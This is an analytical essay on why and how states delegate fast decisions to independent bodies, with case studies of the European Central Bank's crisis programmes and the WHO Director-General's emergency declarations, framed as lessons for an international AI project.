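# Delegating time-critical decisions to independent executives and technical committees in international organizations

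## What delegating a fast decision means, and why states do it

States set up international organizations, usually by treaty, to do together what they cannot do well alone. Member governments make most of the important decisions, through representatives who meet in councils, boards and assemblies. But they have delegated some decisions to the official who heads the organization or to a committee of specialists, partly so that those decisions can be made faster. Anyone designing an international AI project, in which several states would jointly develop or host frontier AI systems, must also choose whether to delegate such decisions.

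A council of ministers can be slow to decide because its members have other jobs, someone has to call a meeting, and the ministers have to clear their positions at home. Where the rules require unanimity, one unwilling minister can delay the decision. A standing committee that already has the authority to act only needs to get its members on the telephone, and it can decide the same night, as the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) did on 18 March 2020. It can act this quickly because states have already agreed on its purpose and powers in a written mandate.

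### Delegation and pooling

In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) speak of international delegation when at least two states authorize an international body to decide something or to act. The states must grant this authority in advance. No state had done so for the G8, so its leaders delegated almost nothing when they reached agreements at their annual meetings.

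Their definition is wide enough to include a council made up of states. They argue that a country that sits on the UN Security Council without a veto has granted authority to the Council, since the Council can bind it over its objection. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, reserve "delegation" for grants to an independent body and use "pooling" for states deciding jointly, often by majority. A state that delegates may find that the delegate has its own agenda, while a state that pools may be outvoted. The narrower usage is better for a question about speed, because states that vote by majority still have to meet, even though none of them can veto the decision.

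Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organizations on pooling and delegation as of 2010 and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which makes rules for shipping, pools a great deal and delegates little. Its assembly votes by simple majority, and its staff mostly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, does the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but every member can veto final decisions. Organizations with a broad range of policies tend to delegate more and pool less, probably because a broad agenda is more likely to include something that matters in domestic politics. These scores describe whole organizations, so they don't show who may act in an emergency.

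Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of authority, but for urgent matters it is enough to distinguish five powers. A body with the power to decide can settle a matter for the states, as the Security Council does with a binding resolution. A body with the power to advise gathers knowledge and makes recommendations, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it assesses existing research. The power to propose can also let a body keep a subject off the agenda. The European Commission can do this by not acting, because it has the sole right to initiate EU legislation. The power to inspect ranges from collecting voluntary reports to making mandatory site visits, and some inspecting bodies may only pass on what they find, while others may declare a state in breach. The power to implement covers spending money and running programmes.

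One organization often holds several of these powers, in different organs. A power can also matter without being legally binding. In May 2006, the committee that monitors the Convention against Torture called on the United States to close the Guantanamo Bay detention facility. The committee could not compel anyone, but its comment drew a great deal of attention.

### Why states do it

Speed, expertise and commitment are the usual reasons, and they don't all call for the same kind of delegate.

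The literature on speed mostly concerns decisions less urgent than those in a crisis. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone 1998) sets out the argument that delegation saves legislators time and effort, since bargaining gets harder as measures become more specific and everyone can see what they stand to lose. Bradley and Kelley likewise note that a standing body can make ongoing decisions so that states need not keep renegotiating. An emergency seems to be the extreme case of this problem. By the time a bank is failing or a disease is crossing borders, each government has a fair idea of who will bear the burden, so it is a bad time to begin negotiating. States that have already agreed on the purpose and limits can leave the particular case to a delegate.

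Expertise is the most familiar reason, and I think the weakest one for handing over the decision itself.

A lack of knowledge gives states a reason to have advisers, but letting those advisers decide takes a further reason. Specialized bodies can learn things that no single state could learn alone; Bradley and Kelley give the example of the World Health Organization (WHO) planning against bird flu with information from many countries. But Majone points out that elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and that governments hire consultants whenever they want them. Venzke, in *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective*, adds that the gains from specialization are greatest when a task is frequent and repetitive. Emergency decisions are rare, so what a delegate can practise is monitoring between emergencies.

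Majone's further reason for delegating is that it makes commitments more believable. Democratic governments hold power for a limited time and cannot bind their successors, so other people discount their promises. For example, once a public utility has built its plant, politicians are tempted to force prices too low to recover the cost, and a company that foresees this will not build. The problem is worse between states, because no government can compel foreigners to believe it. If several countries agree to fine industrial polluters heavily, each has a motive to go easy on its own firms, and the others can't easily check. Handing enforcement to an independent body makes the promise more believable. The same reasoning applies to promises about future emergencies, where the right action may hurt a powerful member.

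Governments that ask for a fast procedure may want speed, but they may also want to distance themselves from the result. Majone discusses the thesis that legislators delegate to shift the blame for failures. Venzke discusses "laundering", in which states use an international body for acts that would look illegitimate, or be illegal, if they did them alone. His example is the UN committee that listed terrorist suspects and so froze their assets. When he wrote in 2008, the committee usually did this without discussion, and there was no judicial review.

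Delegation also has drawbacks, which Bradley and Kelley think are greatest where security is involved. They stress that how much a state loses depends on what it would otherwise have done. The Dominican Republic and Iran may in theory take on the same restrictions on nuclear weapons by accepting the authority of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only Iran gives up a real option.

### Agents and trustees

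Political scientists usually analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics. A principal grants authority to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, require that the principal also be able to take the authority back. The agent often knows more than the principal, which may be why the principal wanted an agent, but the agent may also have different goals. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues call unwanted independent action "slack" and divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. Some loss is unavoidable, since the principal must spend resources choosing and supervising even a faithful agent.

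They also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the freedom a principal deliberately writes into the mandate, by setting a goal and letting the agent choose how to reach it. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but on this account they had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results.

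Urgency makes a delegate harder to control, because close supervision during an emergency uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. States therefore have to exercise most of their control beforehand, through the wording of the mandate and the choice of delegate, or afterwards, through review and reappointment.

In *Agents or Trustees?*, Alter (2008) argues that some delegates are not agents in this sense. States choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, give it authority to decide by its own best judgment or professional criteria, and have it act for a beneficiary other than themselves. She builds on Majone's later argument that a delegate who takes orders from the politicians who made a promise does nothing to make that promise more believable. Governments choose a trustee because it will not simply obey them. Threats to cut its budget or rewrite its mandate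 work poorly, since a trustee may accept the punishment rather than lose its professional standing. That leaves states to argue with it in public or keep issues away from it.

Alter distinguished agents from trustees in writing about international courts. *Accountable to Whom and How?* (da Conceicao-Heldt, 2016) applies the distinction to executive bodies, treating the European Commission as an agent under formal supervision and the ECB as a trustee held accountable more through its peers and its reputation.

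Scholars dispute how far trustees escape control. Alter quotes the legal scholar Paul Stephan, who holds that international judges know they can be replaced and so avoid upsetting the governments that nominate them. Alter replies that nobody can test this claim, because a judge who never provokes a sanction might be timid or might simply agree with the governments. Some evidence complicates the trustee account. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU secondary legislation and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints on the Commission were more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. States that want a believable commitment apparently still constrain the delegate. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, report that elected politicians have seldom taken formal powers back for long and have frequently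 widened them. To rein in a delegate, politicians often use controls they already hold, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization. Alter therefore seems right that rewriting the mandate is a weak threat, and Stephan seems right that appointments matter.

### Five questions and two intervals

Whether a delegate is an agent or a trustee says little about what happens on the night. For that, five questions are more useful.

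1. Who may start the process? If only one official can put a matter forward, that official can also block it by staying silent.
2. Who decides? The person who signs may be following a committee's advice, or may be free to ignore it.
3. Who can stop the decision, and by when? Some arrangements give a political body a fixed period in which to object, an objection window. What happens if it does nothing is the default. Since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed that a member accepts a new rule unless it objects within a set time, because formal ratification by two-thirds of the members had become hard to reach as membership grew.
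4. Who has the means to carry it out? The Security Council can mandate a peacekeeping mission in a binding resolution, but it has no troops until individual states supply them.
5. Who reviews it? Courts, parliaments and outside evaluators can all do so, with different powers and at different speeds.

The delay has two parts. Recognition time runs from the start of an event until the responsible body knows that a decision is needed. Decision time runs from then until a decision takes effect, including any objection window that must close first. Delegating the power to decide shortens only decision time. Suppose an outbreak goes unnoticed for three weeks and a council then needs five days to meet and agree. Delegating the decision to a director who can make it in one day would save four of the twenty-six days. Having an inspector report the outbreak after one week would save fourteen, even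 if the council still took five days to decide.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

People need a reason other than an election to accept the decisions of an unelected body. Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who takes part, such as elected ministers or all the affected states. Throughput legitimacy is based on how properly the body reaches its decision, including whether it follows its rules, hears those concerned and gives reasons. Output legitimacy is based on how good the results are. Delegation usually gives up some input legitimacy in the hope of gaining output legitimacy, and whether the public accepts that exchange is an empirical question. Majone warns that elected governments can transfer their powers to an independent body but not their own legitimacy, and that this loss may be the most serious drawback of delegating. He recommends improving accountability through published reasons,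 hearings and judicial review rather than reducing independence. A decision taken overnight leaves little time for hearings, so accountability for fast decisions depends mostly on the reasons the delegate records at the time and on whoever examines them later.

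## A committee that decides and acts on its own: the European Central Bank

The ECB runs monetary policy for the 21 countries that use the euro, with the primary aim of keeping prices stable. It sets the interest rates at which banks borrow from it and deposit money with it, and it buys and sells bonds. Its Governing Council needs no government's approval for these decisions and can create the money to carry them out, so it can do more overnight than most international bodies can. The Council has acted quickly in several market panics, but under essentially the same rules it took more than two years to find a lasting answer to the euro crisis that began in 2010.

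### The Governing Council

Six members of the Council form the Executive Board, which manages the bank day to day, and the others are the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. Heads of state or government choose the Executive Board by qualified majority for a single eight-year term. Each euro country appoints its own governor for a term of at least five years. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), a protocol to the EU treaties, no member of the Council may seek or take instructions from a government or an EU institution, and the governments promise not to try to influence them.

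Although the Governing Council includes a governor from each country, the ban on instructions makes it, at least in law, a delegate rather than a place where states pool their decisions. Governments also have few ways to punish a member who displeases them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove an Executive Board member early, and only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post, at the request of the Governing Council or the Board itself. A governor dismissed by their home country can challenge the dismissal in the same court.

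Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, which changed the voting. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026), in *A new member at the table*, explain that the six Executive Board members always vote, while the 21 governors share 15 votes in a monthly rotation. The governors of the five largest countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four of these votes, and the other sixteen share eleven. Six governors therefore have no vote each month (the article gives the number as four, which does not fit its other figures). Governors without a vote still attend, receive all the papers and speak. If one more country joins, the statute requires a new rotation with three groups.

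The Council usually works by consensus, so the right to speak may matter as much as the right to vote. When it does vote on monetary policy, a simple majority is enough and the President breaks ties. Eleven of the 21 votes can therefore settle a matter, and no country has a veto. Votes are weighted by each country's share of the ECB's capital only on questions such as the distribution of profits and losses.

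The Council can meet at short notice. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Central Bank* (2004), the President may call a meeting whenever he or she thinks it necessary, and must call one if three members ask. Members could meet by teleconference unless at least three governors objected; *Decision (EU) 2024/2023 of the European Central Bank* (2024) changed this to videoconference. Papers normally go out eight days ahead, except in emergencies. The Council can also decide in writing, but a call is quicker because members normally get at least five working days to consider a written proposal. If fewer than two-thirds of the voting members take part in a meeting, the President may convene an extraordinary meeting that can decide without a quorum, so absent members cannot delay a decision for long.

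The Executive Board prepares these meetings and drafts the agenda, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the others discuss. The president of the EU's council of ministers and a member of the European Commission may attend but cannot vote.

### How it pays for its decisions

The ECB and the national central banks don't have to raise money before spending it in an emergency, whereas a government needs a budget and an international organization usually needs contributions from its members. When a central bank buys a bond, it credits the account that the seller's bank holds with it, and this credit is new money. The European Union's statute allows the ECB and the national central banks to buy and sell securities in the market and to lend to banks against adequate collateral, meaning assets that the lender can keep if the borrower fails to repay. The ECB's paid-up capital is €9 billion,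 according to Baez Seara and Deyanova, but the programme it announced in March 2020 had a ceiling of €750 billion.

The main limits on the ECB are therefore legal. The statute bars it from lending to governments and from buying bonds directly from them, but it may buy the same bonds from investors who already hold them. If investors know that the central bank will soon buy a government's bonds from them, they will lend to that government at lower interest rates, and the government may end up nearly as well off as if it had sold to the central bank directly. Members of the Governing Council have argued since 2010 about how much the ECB can buy in the market before it is indirectly financing governments.

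The purchases can also cost taxpayers money. If a government defaults, the central banks holding its bonds lose money and have less profit to pass on to their own treasuries. So a committee that takes no instructions can expose countries to fiscal risks that their parliaments never voted on. That is a good reason to hesitate, and it applied even in March 2020, when the committee acted with very little delay.

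### March 2020

When the Governing Council held a scheduled meeting on 11 and 12 March 2020, Italy was already in lockdown and members expected other countries to follow. According to the ECB's account of the meeting, they thought their staff's latest forecasts already looked outdated. They unanimously agreed to offer banks extra loans immediately, to offer cheaper long-term loans to banks that kept up their own lending, and to buy an additional €120 billion of bonds by the end of the year. Someone remarked that the disruption in markets would justify a larger sum. Members also attached great importance to unity, which may have favoured a package that nobody opposed.

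The presentation went badly. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's President, told journalists that she had no "claim to history for being 'whatever it takes' number two", alluding to the pledge her predecessor Mario Draghi had made to calm markets in 2012. *ECB*, a research note from the Dutch bank ING, contrasts this remark with her reversal six days later. Agence Europe's *renewed commitment to use all available monetary instruments* (2020) describes her statements as ambiguous about whether the ECB would intervene if investors speculated against the debt of a country such as Italy. The Governing Council soon issued a unanimous statement to remove the doubt.

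On Wednesday 18 March it met again by teleconference. According to the ECB's *Meeting of 18 March 2020* (2020), Isabel Schnabel, the Executive Board member who presented the state of the markets, reported that euro area shares had lost nearly 40 per cent of their value since 20 February and bank shares close to half. Several kinds of assets had no buyers. The gap between the interest rates paid by weaker governments and by Germany had widened, although it had narrowed considerably that day, which the account attributes partly to the ECB's own purchases and partly to expectations that it would do more. The ECB worries about such gaps because its interest rate decisions are supposed to affect borrowers in every euro country. When investors sell off one country's bonds, firms and households there may face higher rates whatever the ECB decides.

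Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist and a member of the Executive Board, then proposed a pandemic emergency purchase programme (PEPP). The ECB and the national central banks would buy up to €750 billion of public and private bonds by the end of 2020. The capital key, a formula based on each country's population and economic output, would remain the benchmark for dividing government bond purchases among countries. The programme would include Greek government bonds, which the ECB's ordinary rules excluded. Lane also proposed buying more kinds of short-term company debt and accepting a wider range of collateral from banks.

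Every member agreed that the situation called for forceful action, and a "large majority" supported the new programme. The ECB did not publish a vote count or name those with doubts. Some members thought a new programme unnecessary and would have preferred to enlarge the existing one or consider Outright Monetary Transactions, the 2012 instrument. Most of their colleagues replied that that instrument was meant for a different emergency, in which investors feared that particular countries might leave the euro, whereas the pandemic had hit every euro country at once. Someone also raised the possibility of cutting interest rates. The disagreement was about the choice of instrument, and nobody argued for waiting, so Bloomberg's *Lagarde Faced Reservations About ECB’s Pandemic Purchase Program* seems to go too far in treating the account as evidence of how divided officials were.

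The more serious disagreement was over the ECB's self-imposed limits on how much it would hold of any one bond issue or any one government's debt. Lane wanted to announce that the Council would consider revising such limits if they got in the way. Some members objected that the limits were among the safeguards that kept the ECB within its mandate, and that talk of lifting them could look like a step towards financing governments. They accepted a carefully worded sentence because of the scale of the disruption. Six days later, the legal act that set up the programme exempted its purchases from those limits. As this example shows, a committee that sets some of its own limits can also suspend them in an emergency, when it most wants to.

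The decision also delegated power to the Executive Board. Under Lane's proposal, the Board could let purchases depart temporarily from the benchmark, buying more in some countries and some kinds of assets when markets there were under strain. The Governing Council kept control of the total and of the decision to end the programme. This meant the full Council did not have to meet every time Italian bonds fell. It also gave the Board's six members discretion over the most politically sensitive part of the programme, whose debt to buy. In the first months, the central banks bought more Italian bonds than the benchmark implied. The Council's rules require the Board to inform the Council promptly of anything it does under delegated powers.

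No government could stop any of this. A vice-president of the European Commission had attended the meeting of 11 and 12 March, but the list of those present on 18 March contains only members of the Governing Council and ECB staff. The governor of Italy's central bank had no vote because the rotation had left him out that month. The ECB announced the programme shortly before midnight the same day and published the account of the discussion about three weeks later. The Governing Council enlarged the programme twice later in 2020, to €1,850 billion.

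Most of the delay came before the teleconference. Counting from 20 February, when share prices began to fall, the ECB took 27 days to reach its main decision and spent only the last evening on the decision itself. Lane said the scale of the problem had not been clear enough on 12 March. This probably explains most of the delay, but some members had already seen the case for a larger programme by then, so reaching agreement may have taken a few of the days.

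### The euro crisis, from May 2010 to September 2012

The Governing Council had decided just as quickly ten years earlier. In the spring of 2010, investors stopped lending to Greece at rates it could afford and began to doubt Portugal, Spain and Ireland. After the Council's scheduled meeting on Thursday 6 May, ECB President Jean-Claude Trichet told journalists that it had not discussed buying government bonds. The Council decided to buy them on Sunday 9 May, according to the legal act that set up the Securities Markets Programme.

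In its announcement on Monday morning, the ECB (2010) said the purchases were meant to repair markets that had stopped working properly, so that its monetary policy would reach the whole euro area. It promised to withdraw from the banking system as much money as the purchases added. It also said it had "taken note" of the euro area governments' promise to meet their budget targets, and of some governments' additional commitments to cut their deficits faster. The committee needed nobody's consent, but it acted alongside the governments, which agreed over the same weekend to create a temporary rescue fund.

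The ECB did not announce how much it would buy, and Axel Weber, president of Germany's central bank and a member of the Council, publicly criticized the programme almost immediately. Investors could see that the ECB was reluctant. By early 2011 it had largely stopped buying.

That summer the panic reached Italy and Spain, whose debts were far larger. On 5 August 2011 the ECB sent each government a confidential letter asking for budget cuts and economic reforms. Trichet and Draghi, then governor of Italy's central bank, signed the letter to Rome. On Sunday 7 August the ECB welcomed the measures the two governments had promised and announced that it would "actively implement" the bond programme. It began buying Italian and Spanish bonds the next day. In September Jürgen Stark, a German member of the Executive Board, announced his resignation, which many attributed to his opposition to the purchases.

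Buying under these terms calmed markets only for a time. Draghi became President in November, and the ECB then lent banks about €1 trillion for three years, and the banks used some of it to buy government bonds. By July 2012 Spain was paying more than 7 per cent to borrow for ten years. In London on 26 July, Draghi declared that, within its mandate, the ECB was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The Governing Council had not yet agreed on a programme. It outlined one on 2 August and settled the terms on 6 September, with one member opposed.

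Under these Outright Monetary Transactions, the ECB could buy a country's shorter-term bonds without a preset limit, but only if the country had first accepted a reform programme with the euro governments' rescue fund. No country applied and the ECB bought nothing, yet Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell considerably. Investors who believed the ECB would buy the bonds had less reason to sell them.

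By attaching this condition to its strongest instrument, the Governing Council partly reversed the delegation. It kept the right to decide whether to buy and when to stop. The Council could otherwise act overnight, but here it had to wait until the governments that controlled the rescue fund had agreed on a programme with the country concerned. In some countries, including Germany, this agreement also required a vote in parliament.

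### Why the backstop took over two years

The Council could meet in a night throughout this period, so the delay must have other causes.

Members disagreed about what their mandate allowed. Draghi and most of the Council thought that fear of a country leaving the euro was itself driving up interest rates in that country, which stopped monetary policy from working there. Jens Weidmann, who had succeeded Weber at the German central bank, thought the purchases came close to financing governments with newly created money. The treaty text did not settle the matter, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the ECB's favour only in 2015. A simple majority could have outvoted the opponents at any time. But a promise to buy without limit works only if investors expect it to last, and open opposition from the central bank of the largest member country gave them reason to doubt that it would.

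The ECB was also waiting for governments to act. Buying a weak country's bonds moves some of the default risk from investors to taxpayers across the euro area, and many members thought elected politicians should make that decision. They also had reason to fear that if the ECB acted first, governments would leave the problem to it. In both 2010 and 2011, the ECB acted only after governments had made promises.

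The third reason was that high interest rates gave governments a motive to cut deficits and change policies they would otherwise have left alone, and a central bank that relieved this pressure would remove the motive. Italy's experience in August 2011 seemed to support this. About three weeks after the ECB began buying its bonds, the Italian government dropped a planned tax on high incomes from its budget package, and it later restored only a milder version. Spain, in contrast, wrote a balanced-budget rule into its constitution within weeks.

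There is a strong case for the ECB's delay. In 2010 the euro area had no permanent rescue fund. The ECB could ask governments for reforms, but it had no accepted way of checking them, and its only sanction against a government that broke its word was to stop buying its bonds, which might have brought back the panic. An unlimited promise in 2010 would have put an unelected committee in charge of large potential transfers between countries, without the consent of those who might pay. By September 2012, governments had signed a treaty on budget discipline, almost finished ratifying a permanent fund, and agreed to put banks under a common supervisor. The German government, which might have fought such a promise in 2010, accepted it. On this view, the delay helped create the political support that made the promise believable, and the same promise two years earlier might have failed.

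The argument is good, but it doesn't justify all of the delay. A temporary fund was operating from the summer of 2010, and the ECB could have offered to buy the bonds of any country that accepted a programme with it. In April and July 2011 the ECB even raised interest rates, because it was more worried about inflation, so part of the problem was that it misjudged the economy. The euro area went back into recession in late 2011, and unemployment reached about 12 per cent in 2013, although nobody can say how much of this an earlier backstop would have prevented.

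In 2020 most of these obstacles were weaker. The shock was nobody's fault, so there was little to gain by keeping up pressure on a government. The risk seemed less one-sided because the shock struck every country and, according to the ECB, members repeatedly mentioned this. They also had several years' experience of buying government bonds on a large scale. An independent committee seems to act fastest when its members agree on who should bear the cost, or can avoid the question. If they disagree, the committee may go a long time without using its power to decide overnight.

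### Greece in June 2015

Freezing a lending limit can be as important as starting a new programme. When a solvent bank runs out of collateral that the ECB accepts, its national central bank may lend to it and bear the risk itself. Central bankers call this emergency liquidity assistance. The ECB's statute does not name this lending, but it lets national central banks perform additional functions unless the Governing Council finds, by two-thirds of the votes cast, that these interfere with the ECB's tasks. In practice, the Bank of Greece asked the Council to accept a ceiling on its emergency lending, and the Council raised that ceiling repeatedly in the first half of 2015 as Greeks withdrew their savings.

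Greece was negotiating with its creditors over a rescue programme due to expire on 30 June. Early on Saturday 27 June, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, announced a referendum on the creditors' terms, and later that day the other euro finance ministers refused to extend the programme. On Sunday the Governing Council kept the ceiling at Friday's level of about €89 billion. Greek banks could not meet further withdrawals without more cash, so the government closed them from Monday and limited withdrawals at cash machines to €60 a day. A week later, with the banks still shut, Greeks rejected the terms by a wide margin, but on 13 July their government agreed to negotiate a new programme on strict conditions. Three days later the Council raised the ceiling by €900 million.

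Formally, the Council had applied a technical rule that emergency loans are for solvent banks with adequate collateral. Much of the Greek banks' collateral depended on the creditworthiness of the Greek state, which was about to lose its rescue programme. Critics saw a central bank coercing an elected government during a referendum campaign. Both descriptions fit, because none of the options was neutral. Raising the ceiling would have financed withdrawals from banks that might be insolvent and relieved the pressure on Greece to settle. If the ECB had recalled its existing loans, the banks would have collapsed. Keeping the ceiling unchanged may have been the most cautious choice, but it still closed the country's banks. The finance ministers had in effect made the decision the day before, when they let the programme lapse, but the ECB carried it out and took much of the blame.

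### June 2022 and since

Two years after the pandemic programme began, the ECB was fighting inflation. At its scheduled meeting on 9 June 2022, the Governing Council announced that it would end net purchases under its older bond programme and raise interest rates in July. Investors sold Italian bonds, and Italy's ten-year borrowing cost passed 4 per cent. At a special meeting on 15 June, the Council decided to reinvest the money from maturing bonds held under the pandemic programme flexibly, so that proceeds from, say, a German bond could go into an Italian one. It also told its committees to speed up work on a new instrument, the Transmission Protection Instrument, which it approved on 21 July.

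The first of these measures reused the freedom that the Council had granted in March 2020 for a temporary pandemic programme. By June 2022 the immediate problem was the market's reaction to higher interest rates. The ECB justified the measure by arguing, correctly, that the pandemic had left lasting weaknesses in the euro area economy. Even so, the measure shows that an emergency power can outlast the emergency for which a committee created it.

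The new instrument also lets the ECB act without waiting for governments. In 2012, a country needed a programme agreed with other governments before the ECB could buy its bonds. Under the 2022 instrument, the Governing Council itself assesses whether a country's policies are sound, using criteria that include compliance with the EU's budget rules. This removes a possible delay of weeks or months, but it also makes the committee the judge of a government's economic policy, a role many of its members had wanted to avoid ten years earlier.

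The special decisions of 2010, 2011, 2020 and 2022 also all came three to six days after a scheduled meeting at which the Council had done less or had said something that unsettled investors. A committee that can reconvene at once can correct a misjudgment within a week, which may matter as much as being right the first time.

The ECB does not need a special meeting for every shock. When war in the Middle East pushed oil above $100 a barrel in 2026, the Governing Council discussed the consequences at its scheduled meeting of 18 and 19 March, as the ECB's *Monetary policy accounts* (2026) record. The ECB's *Meeting of 29-30 April 2026* (2026) refers to the March meeting as the previous monetary policy meeting, and neither account mentions an emergency decision. Inflation was the main worry this time, and government bond markets had stayed open and working.

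## An executive who must hear experts but need not follow them: the WHO Director-General

The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and a committee of experts only advises. Member states elect the Director-General for a five-year term, renewable once, and the Director-General may not take instructions from any government. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health minister and foreign minister of Ethiopia, has held the post since 2017. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state and which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, allow him to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A declaration spends no money, unlike a bond purchase by the ECB, but governments care about it because it can bring a country aid and also reduce its trade and tourism.

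### From a report to a declaration

The Director-General usually learns of an outbreak from the state where it occurs. Its health authorities assess the event with a short questionnaire on whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, and whether it is likely to spread abroad or lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first case, so the rule doesn't help if nobody has detected the outbreak. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and offer to help investigate, but the state may decline the offer.

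Under Article 12, whose amended text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Director-General must consult the state concerned if he thinks an emergency is under way. If the state agrees with him, he needs the experts' advice only on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, he must ask an Emergency Committee whether the event is an emergency. The state can therefore force a committee meeting by objecting, but it cannot veto a declaration. Until May 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency, whatever the state thought.

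Articles 48 and 49 give the Director-General a good deal of control over this committee. He picks its members from a roster of experts, though an affected state should nominate at least one of them. He also decides when it meets and what is on its agenda, and his staff draft the recommendations it discusses. Members elect their own chair, may meet by teleconference, and hear the affected states before they deliberate in private. They then send their views to the Director-General, who makes the final determination.

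Article 12 lists five matters he must consider:

- the information that the affected state has provided
- the questionnaire
- the committee's advice
- the scientific evidence
- the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

The article does not rank them. The Director-General must also apply a three-part definition: the event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

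After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which may cover travellers, cargo and medical supplies. They expire after three months, but he can extend them for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue beyond the second annual assembly of member states after the declaration. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice", a phrase that appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government that goes further than the recommendations, for example by banning flights, must give WHO its reasons but does not need permission.

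### Monkeypox, June and July 2022

Monkeypox, which WHO has since renamed mpox, had killed people in parts of Africa for decades when, in May 2022, doctors in Europe began to find cases with no link to the region. Tedros convened a committee on 23 June. Since the beginning of May, 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases, mostly among men who have sex with men, and one death. According to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), the members resolved "by consensus" to advise against a declaration, although a few disagreed. Case numbers in some of the first countries seemed to be levelling off, and members worried that stigma would hinder the response. All of them nevertheless acknowledged that the event was an emergency in the ordinary sense. Tedros followed their advice.

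The committee also listed developments that should make it reconsider, including faster growth in cases over the next 21 days, spread to more countries, cases among sex workers or people with weak immune systems, more severe illness, and changes in the virus. Such a list can save time later because the members have already agreed on which developments would be cause for concern.

By the second meeting, on Thursday 21 July, the year's count had reached 14,533 cases in 72 countries, with five deaths, all in Nigeria and the Central African Republic. Fifteen of the 16 members took part, nearly all by video, and the meeting lasted seven hours. WHO (2022) reported that two of the nine considerations on the list had changed significantly: more countries had found their first cases, and numbers had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. The outbreak as a whole was growing only slightly faster.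 Even with the list, the members could not agree on any advice. Their report describes a range of views without giving numbers, but Tedros told journalists that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had favoured one.

Those in favour argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. They thought cases were underreported and nobody fully understood how the virus was now spreading. They also thought it might establish itself permanently, because immunity had declined since the eradication of smallpox, a related disease. Some also saw a moral duty to use every available tool, since the people most affected outside Africa belonged to the community that had suffered first from HIV. They expected a declaration to release money and help countries share vaccines more fairly.

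The opponents pointed out that WHO's own staff still rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high only in Europe, as they had in June. Twelve countries had most of the cases, none of them showed exponential growth, and the illness was seldom severe. The opponents argued that health services could still hope to stop the outbreak by concentrating on men with many partners. A declaration might do harm, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and might lead people who did not need the scarce vaccines to seek them. Governments in richer countries had already responded to the earlier warnings.

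The two groups were partly answering different questions. The supporters relied mainly on the definition, which concerns the event, whereas many of the opponents' reasons concerned the effects of declaring. The definition does not require a declaration to be useful, but the Director-General would be foolish to ignore its effects, and Tedros had told the committee that the decision involved many factors and that its ultimate goal was to protect public health. An expert in epidemics has no special authority on whether a declaration will embolden the police in a country that criminalizes gay men or persuade a finance ministry to act. This seems a good reason to leave the final decision to someone other than the experts.

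Tedros declared the emergency on Saturday 23 July, two days after the meeting. He publicly went through the five matters and said that the disease had spread rapidly through new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well enough. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency without the committee's support.

Reported cases worldwide peaked within about a month of the declaration, and the Director-General ended the emergency in May 2023. This doesn't show whether the declaration's supporters or its opponents were right. The United States declared its own emergency in August 2022 and health services expanded vaccination, but many men had already changed their behaviour, and the opponents had correctly noticed that some countries were past their peak.

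### January 2020

Two and a half years earlier, Tedros had faced a committee that was at least as divided, and he had waited to declare an emergency. The committee met on 22 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China, could not agree, and met again the next day. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said that opinion was split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration because there were few cases outside China. They also complained that the Regulations had no intermediate level of alert. Tedros flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and reconvened the committee on 30 January. Almost all the members now favoured a declaration, and he made it that evening. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700 in a week.

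The delay may have mattered less than those figures suggest. China had closed off Wuhan on 23 January, and many other governments did little in the month after the declaration, so it isn't clear that they would have done more if it had come a week earlier. Still, the Regulations did not require Tedros to wait for agreement. A review panel later concluded that he could have declared the emergency on 22 January.

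The Director-General had the same legal freedom to depart from his experts' advice in 2020 as in 2022, but he did not use it until 2022, when the politics were different. A declaration in January 2020 would have singled out one powerful country, whereas by July 2022 monkeypox was in 72 countries and no single government had much reason to take offence. Criticism of his caution over COVID-19 may also have convinced him that declaring too late was worse than declaring too early.

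### Restraint, cover or delay

One view is that the committee restrains the Director-General even though he need not follow its advice, because WHO publishes the committee's reasons and he has to give better ones in public if he overrules it. This restraint matters because the affected country can lose visitors and export markets after an unnecessary declaration. Governments that expect this may report the next outbreak later, which would lengthen recognition time for everyone. Critics accused WHO of raising too much alarm over swine flu in 2009, when the illness turned out to be mild for most people.

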